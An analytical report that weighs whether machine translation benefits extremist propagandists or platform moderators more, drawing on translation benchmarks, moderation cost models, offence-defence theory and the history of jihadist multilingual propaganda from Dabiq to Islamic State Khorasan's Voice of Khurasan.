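# Machine Translation of Extremist Content: Whether It Helps Propagandists or Moderators More

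## How machine translation and content moderation work across languages

Machine translation is translation by software, either a program built only to translate or a general language model like those behind chatbots. Content moderation is finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and acting on them. A militant group that once needed a volunteer translator for every language can now turn one statement into a dozen languages in minutes. Moderators at a platform that employs no Somali speaker can use the same technology to read a Somali post in English. Which side gains more depends on how well software translates the languages in which extremists recruit, whether it translates better into or out of them, and what platforms do with the posts their moderators can now read.

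### How software learns to translate

Early machine translation systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand for each pair of languages. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2025) traces the field from those systems through the statistical systems of the late 1980s and 1990s to today's neural networks. Since the shift to statistical methods, systems have been trained on parallel text, which is the same sentence in two languages, such as European Parliament proceedings or Bible verses.

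During training, a neural model receives a source sentence and the opening words of its translation, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the human translator's word more probable. After many millions of these adjustments, the model can handle vocabulary, word order and many idioms without hand-written rules. When a language has little parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), engineers translate ordinary text in that language into English by machine and train on the resulting pairs, a method called back-translation. They also train one model on many languages at once, so that patterns from Hindi help with a related language such as Bhojpuri.

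Developers train general language models differently from earlier translation systems. The models learn to predict the next word across enormous quantities of ordinary text in many languages, most of it not paired with translations, and they learn to translate almost as a by-product. Users can also ask for a formal tone, a fixed glossary or slang. By 2025 these models led the field. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports the results of that year's round of an annual translation competition in which professional annotators score the entries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translation.

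### Why quality falls

Machine translation is generally better for languages with more parallel text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) plots the quality of a Meta system that accepts more than 1,600 languages against the number of parallel texts (mostly single sentences) available for each language. Quality changes clearly at about one million texts, below which the paper calls a language low-resource, and again near 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source. But some languages with almost no data are translated well because they closely resemble a large neighbouring language, and a few with more than a million texts are translated badly because the texts are poor or narrow in subject.

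A language can have many speakers and still have little text for training models. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a web collection of over four billion non-English documents, according to Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Russian alone accounts for 13.3%. The text that does exist is often unlike social media posts. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, write that data for low-resource languages contains a lot of scraped mistranslations, religious texts and Wikipedia articles.

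Machine translation also works less well on dialects, for a related reason. Arabic speakers use Standard Arabic in formal writing and their own dialect in much of their online chat, but training data are often labeled only "Arabic". *Rosetta at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports that a translation model adapted to Arabic dialects scored 33 for Jordanian and 12 for Mauritanian on a scale that measures overlap with a human translation.

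Mixed-language posts are even harder. A user may move between Somali, Arabic and English within one sentence, but much software begins by assigning each post a single language. That step is unreliable even on clean text. In results that Azime and colleagues compiled, the best of three models from 2024 and 2025 identified the language correctly 80% of the time for African languages, compared with 98% for western, northern and southern European languages.

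### Languages covered and languages translated well

Meta's system accepts 1,600 languages. To estimate how many it translates well, Alastruey and colleagues collected human ratings on a scale with a maximum of 5, worked out how an automatic quality score maps onto them, and applied the mapping to Bible passages translated into English from 1,560 languages. About 440 languages scored above 2.5, the point at which the core meaning survives in most sentences, and about 130 scored above 3.5, which the team calls good. Meta's earlier 200-language system had 221 passable languages and about the same 130 good ones. The newer system therefore accepts eight times as many languages and translates twice as many passably, but translates about the same number well. Bible text is also a generous test, since the system was trained on other books of the same Bible.

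Translating out of a low-resource language is easier than translating into it. When people rated translations in 57 language directions, Meta's system averaged 3.26 from low-resource into better-resourced languages and 2.99 the other way. The strongest rival, an older system, averaged 2.69 and 1.61. Both systems mostly received the lowest possible rating for translating Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script. Kanuri is the main language of Borno, the Nigerian state where Boko Haram began. Moderators and analysts mostly need to read such languages, while propagandists need to write in them, so the difference between directions favours moderators and analysts. But that difference is shrinking, from more than a point for the older system to about a quarter of a point for Meta's.

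The newest figures are much higher. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, November 2026) compared dozens of systems on 33 better-covered languages and 64 lower-resource ones. Two AI models scored each translation from 0 to 100 against a human reference. The scores below are for translation to and from English.

| System | 33 better-covered languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
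| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Tencent Hy-MT3, largest version | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Tencent Hy-MT2, largest version | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model | 84.9 | 59.1 |

On this test, the strongest general models now translate lower-resource languages nearly as well as higher-resource ones, and Tencent closed most of its own gap in one model generation. Cheap and older systems still do worse on lower-resource languages. This matters for moderation because a platform that wants to translate every post has a strong reason to use a cheap model, while someone translating a single statement can afford the best one.

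These scores likely overstate quality in real use, partly because the test sentences are clean, edited prose. On 5,000 samples from real use, 31.8% of the new Tencent model's translations contained at least one mistranslation, down from 56.0% for its predecessor, although only 2.2% were poor overall. AI judges and automatic measures can also miss gross failures. At WMT25, an earlier Tencent entry came first on automatic scores in every language pair but one, yet human annotators gave its Egyptian Arabic 3.2 out of 100 and its Bhojpuri 1.7. Kocmi and colleagues noted that systems tended to produce Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian, an error that automatic measures are likely to overlook because they typically do not check the output language.

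Even in well-resourced languages, the tools for measuring translation quality have not kept up with the translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested whether older automatic metrics could pick the best of eight translations from English into Chinese or Russian. The metrics succeeded about one time in eight, no better than guessing. Strong AI judges succeeded about one time in five for Chinese and more than one in three for Russian. Human judgement is less reliable in rarer languages, where *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a severe drop in agreement between annotators. For Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) shows that one popular metric rates any two texts in the same language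 as more than 99% similar, so it cannot tell good output from bad.

Independent human scoring is the best check on translation quality, but it covers few languages. At WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, a low-resource language, but no system passed 10 in Maasai, also low-resource, where several produced Swahili instead. The human Maasai translation scored only 9.6, so the references or the annotation were probably at fault too. WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) lists 23 language directions planned for human evaluation in the 2026 round, including Egyptian Arabic, Kazakh and Indonesian but not Somali, Pashto, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili or Bengali.

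### What moderators look for

Terrorist content is material that supports or promotes a designated terrorist group or its violence. Extremist content is a wider category that also includes propaganda for violent or supremacist movements that no government has designated. Hate speech attacks people for their race, religion or a similar trait, whether or not its author belongs to a movement.

Software copes very differently with hate speech and terrorist content because hate speech is often recognizable from its words, such as slurs and threats, while terrorist content often is not. A claim of responsibility can read like a news agency report, and a recruitment essay can read like a sermon. They break the rules because of who issued them and for what purpose, so a journalist who quotes the same claim may not break any rule.

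### One post through moderation

If a sympathiser reposts a clip from an Islamic State video with a Somali caption, a large platform first checks the upload by hash matching. Software reduces the clip to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known terrorist material, which companies share through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The caption's language does not affect the comparison, so the copied footage matches as long as somebody has already identified the original.

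However, the fingerprint protects only against copies. If the sympathiser posts a new text, the list contains nothing to match it. A new voice-over will not match either, even where the old pictures beneath it do. Machine translation produces this kind of material by putting an old message into words that no database contains.

A post that matches nothing goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform can run a classifier on the original Somali (native classification) or translate the post into English and classify the translation (translate-then-classify). Nicholas and Bhatia reported in 2023 that Meta used a multilingual model to detect harmful content in over 100 languages, and that Alphabet's Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, covered 18. Multilingual models carry associations from English into languages with less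 data, where those associations do not always fit. A model may link "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for the bird can be an insult.

Platforms typically remove posts with very high scores automatically, send doubtful ones to human reviewers, and leave the rest up unless users report them. A reviewer who reads Somali can recognise a group's stock phrases, a coded reference to a dead commander, or sarcasm, but one working from a machine translation sees only what the translation preserved. If nobody on duty reads the language, translation may be the only alternative to leaving the post in the queue.

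Platforms remove posts the same way in every language. They delete the post, may suspend the account, and can add a new fingerprint to the shared list so that hash matching catches the next copy. Language matters again on appeal, because the user has to understand the notice and explain, for example, that the clip illustrated a news report, and whoever decides the appeal has to understand the explanation. A mistranslation that misled the original reviewer will mislead a second one who relies on the same software.

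### Measuring a classifier

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rule, and it has a large effect on precision.

In a set of one million posts in one language, where one in a thousand promotes a terrorist group, a classifier with 90% recall finds 900 of the 1,000 terrorist posts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts, it adds 9,990 false alarms, and its precision is about 8%. If only one post in ten thousand promotes a terrorist group, precision falls below 1%. The same classifier would have a precision near 99% on a test set that is half terrorist content. Platforms therefore often use classifier scores to decide which posts reviewers see first.

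Meta's *Omnilingual MT* project includes a translator and a toxicity classifier, OmniTOX, that covers 1,600 languages. Alastruey and colleagues report an average score of 0.86 across 30 of them, meaning that if the classifier is given one toxic and one harmless sentence at random, it ranks the toxic one higher about 86% of the time. This score does not depend on how common toxic content is, so it cannot show what share of the posts flagged on live traffic would be toxic. It also measures only the detection of insulting or abusive language, and a courteous recruitment essay should score low on that. Most research on classifiers across languages measures toxicity or hate speech, partly because terrorist material is hard to collect and legally risky to share. Good results on abuse in Amharic or Bengali are therefore weak evidence that the same classifier would catch a militant group's bulletin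 in those languages.

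## What theory predicts when translation becomes cheap

Propagandists and moderators get cheap translation at about the same time, so the outcome depends on which of them can do more with it. Military theorists have asked the same question about machine guns, barbed wire and cyberweapons. They use the term "offence-defence balance" to describe whether a technology makes attack or defence relatively cheaper.

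### The idea and its critics

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with the foundational article, published in 1978. Jervis distinguished between how effective spending on attack is against spending on defence and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

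Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that the theory had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure the balance. The dispute continues, and *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) begins by asking whether a meaningful balance exists at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe get round the problem by speaking of "an" offence-defence balance, which holds only for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of opponents.

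Propagandists aim to put terrorist content in front of people who read a given language. A natural measure of their success is exposure, meaning how often users see or engage with a post before the platform removes it. Cheap translation shifts the balance towards propagandists if exposure rises while both sides' spending stays the same.

### Why the size of the effort matters

Cheap translation lets each side do more with the same money. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens in a conflict when both sides' efforts grow together. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because the attacker can go around it. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender has closed most of the gaps.

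Their cyberattack model can be adapted to languages. In the original, an attacker and a defender each search a program at random for flaws, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. Suppose a platform's users write in 100 languages, propagandists publish in A of them, and moderators can police D of them. If both sides cover languages at random, the expected number of languages with unmoderated propaganda is A × (100 − D) / 100. A propagandist who can see which languages are unmoderated does better, reaching A or 100 − D of them, whichever is smaller.

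| Languages each side covers | Unmoderated languages reached at random | Unmoderated languages reached by picking gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If propagandists target the languages a platform doesn't moderate, the peak doubles but stays in the same place. Equal improvements in translation for both sides help propagandists when the platform moderates fewer than half of its users' languages, and help moderators when it moderates more than half.

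This pattern depends on the defender being able to hold any point it fully covers and eventually cover every point. Neither is certain in moderation. A classifier that covers Somali still misses some Somali posts. A platform can eventually cover all its languages, but a group it shuts out can move to another platform or run its own server.

If moderation misses some posts in every language, missile defence is the better comparison, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker in that case. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so a ship that faces twice as many missiles with twice as many interceptors takes twice as many hits. Similarly, a classifier that misses one terrorist post in ten lets through 10 posts out of 100 and 1,000 out of 10,000. Moderation software can't run out the way interceptors can, but human reviewers have limited hours. Machine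 translation lets propagandists publish more posts in more languages, so a platform could close its language gaps and still let more terrorist content through.

### Who gains from a tool that everyone can use

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps people who misuse it more than people who guard against misuse. Attackers gain little from knowledge they would have obtained anyway, and nothing from knowledge they cannot apply. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use a tool but could not have made it.

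By that reasoning, machine translation helps a lone sympathiser who reads only Arabic more than an organisation with loyal volunteer translators. The same holds for moderators. Meta builds its own translation models, but a small file-sharing site with no language staff can now buy translation tools it could never have developed. The biggest changes should therefore come among small groups and platforms, which had the least translation capacity to begin with.

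Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and a website can apply the fix for every user at once. Social weaknesses are harder to fix. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. Moderation falls between these two cases. A platform can switch on a new classifier for all its users overnight, but the classifier has to catch messages that look ordinary and are in the reader's own language.

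Detection is also limited because attackers can adapt their material to a known detector, and a detector that works in principle may cost too much or raise too many false alarms. A detector for machine-translated text would be of little use anyway, since many innocent users translate their posts. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps defenders less in AI than in computer security. They wrote about whether to publish, a decision made long ago for translation, but their questions about who can use a tool and who can spread a defence still apply.

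### What each side has to get right

A propagandist needs only one passable translation to reach readers in a new language. Translating a statement into more languages also raises the chance that at least one version gets past moderators. If moderators catch nine copies in ten in every language, a statement in one language has a 10% chance of surviving. With versions in 20 languages, the chance that at least one survives is 88%, if the chances are independent. On average, two of the 20 survive, though each reaches only people who read that language.

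Propagandists can also target the languages that platforms moderate worst, but software often writes those languages worst too, as with Kanuri, and a group wants readers it can recruit or inspire. Errors matter less for propagandists than for moderators. A clumsy sentence may embarrass an official outlet that claims religious authority, but a supporter can usually shrug it off. A moderator's error can delete a journalist's report or close an innocent person's account.

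Moderators have to watch every language, but they can use the same system for all of them. A platform that has identified an Arabic statement can translate new posts into English and look for the same statement in the results, because 20 translations of one text still contain the same claims in the same order. This would catch some of the copies that hash matching misses when the words change.

Platforms also control distribution. They can hold back a doubtful post until someone has read it, and they can suspend the account behind it, so they do not need to catch every post. If a classifier with only 50% recall checks ten extremist posts from one account, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand. This assumes the misses are independent, but a classifier that cannot handle a dialect may miss all ten for the same reason.

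### Twenty languages at current prices

Translating a 10,000-word publication into 20 languages produces 200,000 words. Linguistica, a translation company, charges the state of South Carolina 8 cents a word for Spanish, 10 cents for Arabic, Swahili or Somali, and 12 to 15 cents for most other languages. At 10 to 15 cents a word, the job would cost $20,000 to $30,000. AdHoc Translations, another vendor, puts professional translation in 2026 at 10 to 30 cents a word, which would bring the cost to as much as $60,000.

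Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $20 per million characters for each target language. Ten thousand English words come to about 60,000 characters with spaces, so translating them into 20 languages uses 1.2 million characters and costs $24, or $14 after the free monthly allowance. Human translators cost roughly 800 to 2,500 times as much.

Extremist groups rarely pay commercial rates because sympathisers translate for free, so machine translation mostly saves them time and people. Producing 200,000 words of translation across 20 languages would take 80 working days at 2,500 words a day, and the group would have to find and trust speakers of each language. Machine translation removes that work only for groups willing to publish unchecked text. A volunteer who proofreads 1,000 words an hour would still need 200 hours, and is unlikely to read all 20 languages. Small supporter outlets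 with no reputation to protect therefore save the most.

### A million posts a day in one language

Moderators have to find a few posts among very many. Suppose that users write a million posts a day in one language and that ten of them are terrorist content. A classifier that catches 90% of those finds nine. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers receive about 1,009 posts to find nine.

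The table below varies one factor at a time. Its review costs assume that three people read each post, and that each person reads 100 posts an hour and earns $20 an hour. These assumptions come from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Twitter.

| Case | Posts flagged a day | Correctly flagged | Precision | Reviewer hours | Cost a day |
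|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 30 | $605 |
| Recall 50% | 1,005 | 5 | 0.5% | 30 | $603 |
| Recall 99% | 1,010 | 9.9 | 1.0% | 30 | $606 |
| False-alarm rate 1% | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% | 300 | $6,005 |
| False-alarm rate 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 8.3% | 3 | $65 |
| One reviewer per post | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 10 | $202 |
| One reviewer, 200 posts an hour | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 5 | $101 |

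The false-alarm rate affects the moderators' workload most. Reducing it tenfold reduces the work almost tenfold, while the fastest review speed in the table reduces the work sixfold. Recall determines how much terrorist content the moderators find but has almost no effect on their workload, because nearly everything they read is harmless.

Translation can therefore help moderators find more terrorist posts while also raising more false alarms. Suppose that translating posts into English raises recall from 50% to 90% but also doubles the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, perhaps because the translation loses the phrases that mark a post as news reporting. Moderators then find four more terrorist posts a day but read about 1,000 more harmless ones, which costs about $150 for each extra terrorist post they find.

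Reviewers also make mistakes. In the starting case, a single reviewer who mistakes 1% of harmless posts for terrorist ones removes ten of them a day, one more than the nine terrorist posts the classifier found. If three reviewers decide by majority vote and err independently, that falls to about one wrongful removal every three days. But reviewers who read the same machine translation are misled by the same translation errors, so they will not err independently.

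At Google's list price, translating a million posts a day costs $2,000 if they average 100 characters, before any volume discount. That is more than three times the cost of review in the starting case. Translating only the 1,009 flagged posts costs about $2. A platform that runs its own translation model would pay less than the list price, but there is still a strong case for classifying posts in the original language and translating only the ones reviewers need to read.

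### Three views of who gains

*Propagandists gain more.* Drawing on monitoring of Islamic State supporters online, Bolpagni (2025) argues in *AI-powered Translation* that AI tools will let them spread official propaganda faster and to more readers. Bolpagni cites a supporter who used AI in 2025 to add English subtitles to an Arabic video, then posted it on a chat server with more than 10,800 users. The movement runs the server itself, so no platform's moderators can remove anything there. Bolpagni also reports that Arabic propaganda is less likely to be removed than English propaganda, and attributes this to a shortage of Arabic-speaking moderators and poor training data on Arabic dialects.

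Jervis's point about moving first also applies. A sympathiser can start using a translation tool in an afternoon, while a platform has to test a classifier in each language before trusting it to remove posts. If this view is right, publications will appear in more languages and sooner after the original, and exposure will grow fastest in the languages that platforms moderate worst.

Bolpagni's evidence only weakly supports the argument. One subtitled video shows that a supporter used the tool but does not show that more people saw the propaganda, and the comparison of Arabic with English includes no figures. The comparison also partly weakens the conclusion, because if Arabic material survives longer than English material, platforms are more likely to remove an English translation than the Arabic original.

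*Moderators gain more.* A group with volunteer translators could already publish in several languages, while a platform with no Somali speaker could not read a Somali post. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, moderators gain more from cheap translation because they had less of the capability beforehand. They mostly translate out of low-resource languages, which software does better than translating into them. A platform can also apply each improvement to all its users at once, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, applied to languages, favours the defender once most languages have some moderation coverage.

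On this view, the gap between English and other languages in the share of terrorist posts removed should narrow, especially where translation has improved most. Groups that already had translators should publish in about as many languages as before. The view is weakest on the false-alarm rate, because a moderator who can read every flagged post still has to read the thousand harmless ones in the example above.

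*Translation is not the limit on moderation.* In *Forgetting the basics?*, McCafferty (2026) identified 158 Facebook accounts in January 2026 that openly supported the Islamic State. Forty-eight used its flag, seal or similar symbols as their profile picture. The accounts shared official videos and newsletters with little attempt to hide them, and had a combined 375,788 followers, counting people who followed several accounts more than once. All 158 were still active in March. Hash matching should have caught much of this material in any language, and McCafferty attributes the failure to weaker policies and the loss of staff and expertise. Tonneau and colleagues found 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months, and likewise blame how platforms allocate resources.

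The costs support this view. Reviewing the flags in the starting case costs about $221,000 a year, compared with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. At the $4.53 hourly wage that Tonneau and colleagues assume for Arabic, the cost falls to about $50,000. A small site could struggle to pay for that in many languages, but a large platform could do so easily.

If staffing and willingness limit moderation, whether terrorist posts stay up should depend on hiring, layoffs and rule changes. When a platform cuts back, more posts should stay up in English as well as Somali. Better translation without more reviewers should change little. McCafferty's sample cannot settle this alone, because it includes only accounts that Facebook missed and does not show how many others it removed. McCafferty also notes that gaps in some languages persisted even when large platforms had mostly driven out the Islamic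 State, which suggests that language was a separate limit.

### What would count against each view

The case that propagandists gain more than moderators would be weaker if machine-translated publications multiplied but few people saw them. To test this, researchers would need to count new language versions and also compare views, shares or followers in each language before and after a group began to use machine translation. The case would also be weaker if most of the new versions were in English, French or other well-moderated languages.

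If a platform introduced better translation for a language and terrorist posts in that language stayed online as long as before, that would be evidence against the view that moderators gain more. A rise in removals would not offset this evidence unless precision was maintained. If removals of harmless posts rose as fast as removals of terrorist ones, the platform would only have become stricter in that language, and the people who use it would be worse off.

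The view that translation does not limit moderators could be tested on a platform that improved its translation while keeping its staffing and rules the same. If exposure to terrorist content then fell in the affected languages but not in English, translation must have been holding the moderators back. A simpler test would compare equally blatant posts in different languages on the same platform. McCafferty does not break the 158 accounts down by language. If most of them posted in languages that Facebook's reviewers cannot read, they would support the conclusion that translation does limit moderators.

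## How jihadist groups published in many languages with human translators

Jihadist groups were publishing in dozens of languages by 2016, years before chatbots could translate. Unpaid sympathisers did much of the translation. Machine translation therefore helps propagandists only to the extent that it adds to these volunteers' already large output.

### From official magazines to volunteer networks

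Al-Qaeda's supporters were looking for translators by 2004. Mansi (2023), in *Paratexts as gatekeepers in online global jihadist translation*, quotes an essay from that year in which a propagandist listed translation teams among the people a planned Global Islamic Media Front would need. Another essay from the same circle invited anyone with language skills to help.

To reach English readers, jihadist groups often found people who could write in English instead of translating. Ingram (2026), in *Voice of Khurasan*, traces English-language jihadist magazines back to the 1980s, when the *Afghan Jehad Quarterly* sought money and recruits for the war against the Soviet Union. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched the most influential one, *Inspire*, in 2010. Two Americans shaped it. Samir Khan was an experienced editor, and Anwar al-Awlaki was a preacher whose tone Ingram compares to a friendly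 older brother's.

Islamic State took the same approach on a larger scale. It declared a caliphate in June 2014, and in July its Al-Hayat Media Center, which produced material for foreign audiences, released the first issue of *Dabiq*. Fifteen issues of roughly 40 to 80 pages appeared over two years. Al-Hayat published the magazine in English first, and then it and allied outlets released some issues in Arabic, German, Russian and French. According to a Wilson Center report that Mansi cites, Islamic State published in nearly 35 languages across all its media in 2016.

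Supporter outlets, run by sympathisers without the group's formal control, took on a growing share of this work. *Islamic Translation Centre (ITC)* (Thakkar, 2022) describes separate Islamic State support wings for different languages. One, Halummu, specialises in translating official material into English, and a supporter-run archive offers translations in languages including Norwegian, Urdu and Swahili. In 2023 an alliance called Fursan al-Tarjuma, "Knights of Translation", reportedly brought together 14 supporter groups working in 18 languages.

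Al-Qaeda was slower to publish in many languages. According to Thakkar, its only dedicated translation unit before mid-2021 translated releases from its Somali and North African affiliates into French. The Islamic Translation Centre, a supporter outlet that relied on unpaid volunteers, appeared in June 2021 and offered al-Qaeda material in 29 languages by November 2022.

These totals are not comparable, and none measures how many people read the material. The 35 languages cover every format from every Islamic State outlet, while the 29 come from one website and include Arabic, the language of many of the originals. A single translated poster can add a language to the total. The Centre's site has material in ten Indian languages, but Thakkar found that most of it was in Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi.

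These translations may not be a purely human baseline, because free translation software was widely available throughout these years and a volunteer could easily have drafted with it and corrected the result. Neither Thakkar nor Mansi could see how the translators worked.

### Who translates, and what they choose

The Islamic Translation Centre asks contributors to use pseudonyms and credits them under those names, often with a surname that shows where they come from, such as "al-Hindi" for an Indian. Thakkar sees this as a way to make supporters feel they belong. Translating also carries less risk than joining a cell. Indian police were arresting suspected al-Qaeda affiliates through 2022, about 40 of them in the state of Assam, while Indian volunteers went on translating under pseudonyms. Replacing volunteers with software would save their time, but the group would lose one of the few jobs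 it can give distant sympathisers.

The volunteers translate attack claims, videos, books and leaders' speeches, and they favour material about local disputes. Indian contributors quickly translated a speech by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's leader, about the headscarf dispute in the state of Karnataka. They also quickly translated a threat of suicide attacks made after a ruling-party spokesperson's remarks about the Prophet Muhammad.

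The amount of Arabic material that is never translated is harder to establish. Thakkar lists what volunteers translated but not what they skipped. The total amount of Arabic material is certainly large. Islamic State's weekly Arabic newsletter, al-Naba, reached issue 533 in February 2026, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, a regular monitoring bulletin. At one issue a week, that is more than ten years of text from a single publication.

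Mansi does give figures for translation in the other direction, into Arabic. In June 2016, two years after *Dabiq* began, a supporter calling himself Aziz Shamr posted Arabic versions of 61 of the 276 articles published by then on a blog. He had translated only about 22% of Islamic State's flagship magazine, although one might expect Arabic speakers to be the group's best-served readers.

### What a human translator adds

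Shamr translated the magazine and rearranged it for Arab readers. *Dabiq* usually opened with a foreword and reports of military operations. Shamr's collection opens with seven long political essays attacking the Muslim Brotherhood, Shia Muslims, and Arab governments and rebels allied with the West. The next 40 articles are mostly about local enemies and religious doctrine, with accounts of attacks toward the end. The last 14 deal mainly with the West, a major target of the English magazine.

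Mansi reads this as a deliberate attempt to fit Islamic State's message to Arab societies living through civil wars and sectarian conflict after the 2011 uprisings. The group was also losing territory in mid-2016, which would explain why a sympathiser might play down old victories. The grouping by subject supports Mansi's reading. But Mansi also raises a simpler explanation for why most of the chosen articles came from issue 7 onwards. Al-Battar, an outlet aligned with Islamic State, had already published issues 4, 5 and 6 in Arabic.

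Al-Battar translated whole issues, kept the order and layout of the English, and named no translators, whereas Shamr signed almost every article and added footnotes. *Dabiq* used "the grayzone" for Muslims who took neither side, and Shamr translated it literally into Arabic and explained in a note that the editor meant neutrality. Elsewhere Shamr added a hadith, a saying attributed to Muhammad, to support a passage about living by the sword. A program that translated *Dabiq* straight through would have given Arabic readers far more of the magazine than Shamr did, in its original order and without the notes. A general language model can write notes too, but somebody has to decide what readers need explained and which articles will move them.

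Islamic State's translators also deliberately kept Arabic religious terms in its English propaganda because of their political and historical weight, according to earlier scholarship that Mansi summarises. One *Dabiq* headline attacks "The Murtadd Brotherhood", using the Arabic for "apostate", and another praises the virtues of "ribat", or guarding a frontier. An English reader has to learn these words from the movement, and knowing them marks the reader as an insider. In Shamr's Arabic the same words are ordinary religious vocabulary, so they don't have this effect. Another scholar whom Mansi discusses argued that the usual English equivalents miss what such terms mean to jihadists, which is also a problem for analysts who rely on translation, and proposed new definitions for ten of them.

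Mansi examined the titles, order, signatures and notes on one blog, and left the wording of the translations to later research. Shamr's identity is unverified, and Mansi has no figures on how many people read the collection. The case shows what a motivated translator can do, but most translators may do less.

### Islamic State Khorasan's separate editions

Islamic State Khorasan Province, the branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, built the most elaborate multilingual operation of recent years. Its media arm, the Al-Azaim Media Foundation, at first served local and regional audiences, and Ingram dates the surge in its output and number of languages to about 2022. According to Thakkar, Al-Azaim wrote in Pashto and translated its material to recruit speakers of Persian, Tajik, Uzbek, Russian and Kyrgyz. It also published in Hindi and in Malayalam and other southern Indian languages.

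Ingram recounts how the branch absorbed members of regional groups after its founding in 2015, including the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. These recruits brought their languages as well as contacts and local knowledge, so the number of languages the branch publishes in partly reflects who had joined.

In January 2022 Al-Azaim launched an English magazine, *Voice of Khurasan*. *Voice of Khorasan Magazine and the Internationalization of Islamic State's Anti-Taliban Propaganda* (Webber, 2022) says the branch used it to promote its own causes and attack its enemies. A Pashto magazine with the same title followed in May. *Islamic State Khorasan Propaganda Targets New Audience with Release of Pashto Magazine* (Valle and Firdous) found that its contents differed considerably from the English magazine's and were aimed at local and regional readers, so it was not a translation.

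The Arabic magazine also differed from the English one. *The Foreign Policy and Enemy Perception of the Islamic State Khorasan Province* compares 26 issues of the two magazines from January 2022 to June 2023. The Arabic one contained more explicit threats and strategic advice directed at regional opponents, while the English one mostly criticised Western and regional governments on ideological grounds. The researchers scanned the pages and machine-translated them before sorting topics and scoring sentiment by computer, which shows how the technology can help analysts. Some of the difference in tone could come from the translation, although the researchers also categorised the material by hand.

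Al-Azaim's editors were therefore commissioning different magazines for different readers rather than translating one magazine into every language, which machine translation would have made easy.

Ingram calls English "largely peripheral" to the branch's propaganda and says the vast majority appears in South and Central Asian languages. *Voice of Khurasan* was meant particularly for South and Central Asian diasporas in the West. It is the branch's best-documented publication partly because it is the one most Western researchers can read.

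### Tajik propaganda before the Moscow attack

On 22 March 2024 gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, killing almost 150 people. Islamic State claimed the attack, which Ingram counts among the Khorasan branch's highest-profile operations. Russian authorities charged four citizens of Tajikistan with carrying it out. If propaganda in a less-moderated language can help produce violence, one would expect to find evidence in this case.

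Tajik propaganda had been available 20 months earlier. In July 2022, Asia-Plus' *Islamic State terror group launches new Tajik propaganda network* (2022) reported that Al-Azaim had a dedicated Tajik outlet on Telegram, which was already overtaking another aimed at the same readers. The branch's magazine had endorsed the outlet in a tribute to a suicide bomber from Tajikistan who attacked a Sikh temple in Kabul that June. The outlet appeared amid rocket attacks on Tajikistan and Uzbekistan and growing hostility towards their governments, and it promised further attacks every week.

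This shows that the branch wanted to reach Tajik speakers and had a channel for doing so, but not how many people followed the channel, whether they were already sympathisers, or whether the men charged over the Moscow attack ever read it. The branch had other ways to find recruits in the region, including the networks of the groups it had absorbed. Ingram considers the new languages crucial to its shift towards attacks abroad, and links it to twelve international plots in 2023 and almost twice as many in 2024. The plots and the propaganda grew over the same period, but a branch with more money, members and ambition would have expanded both.

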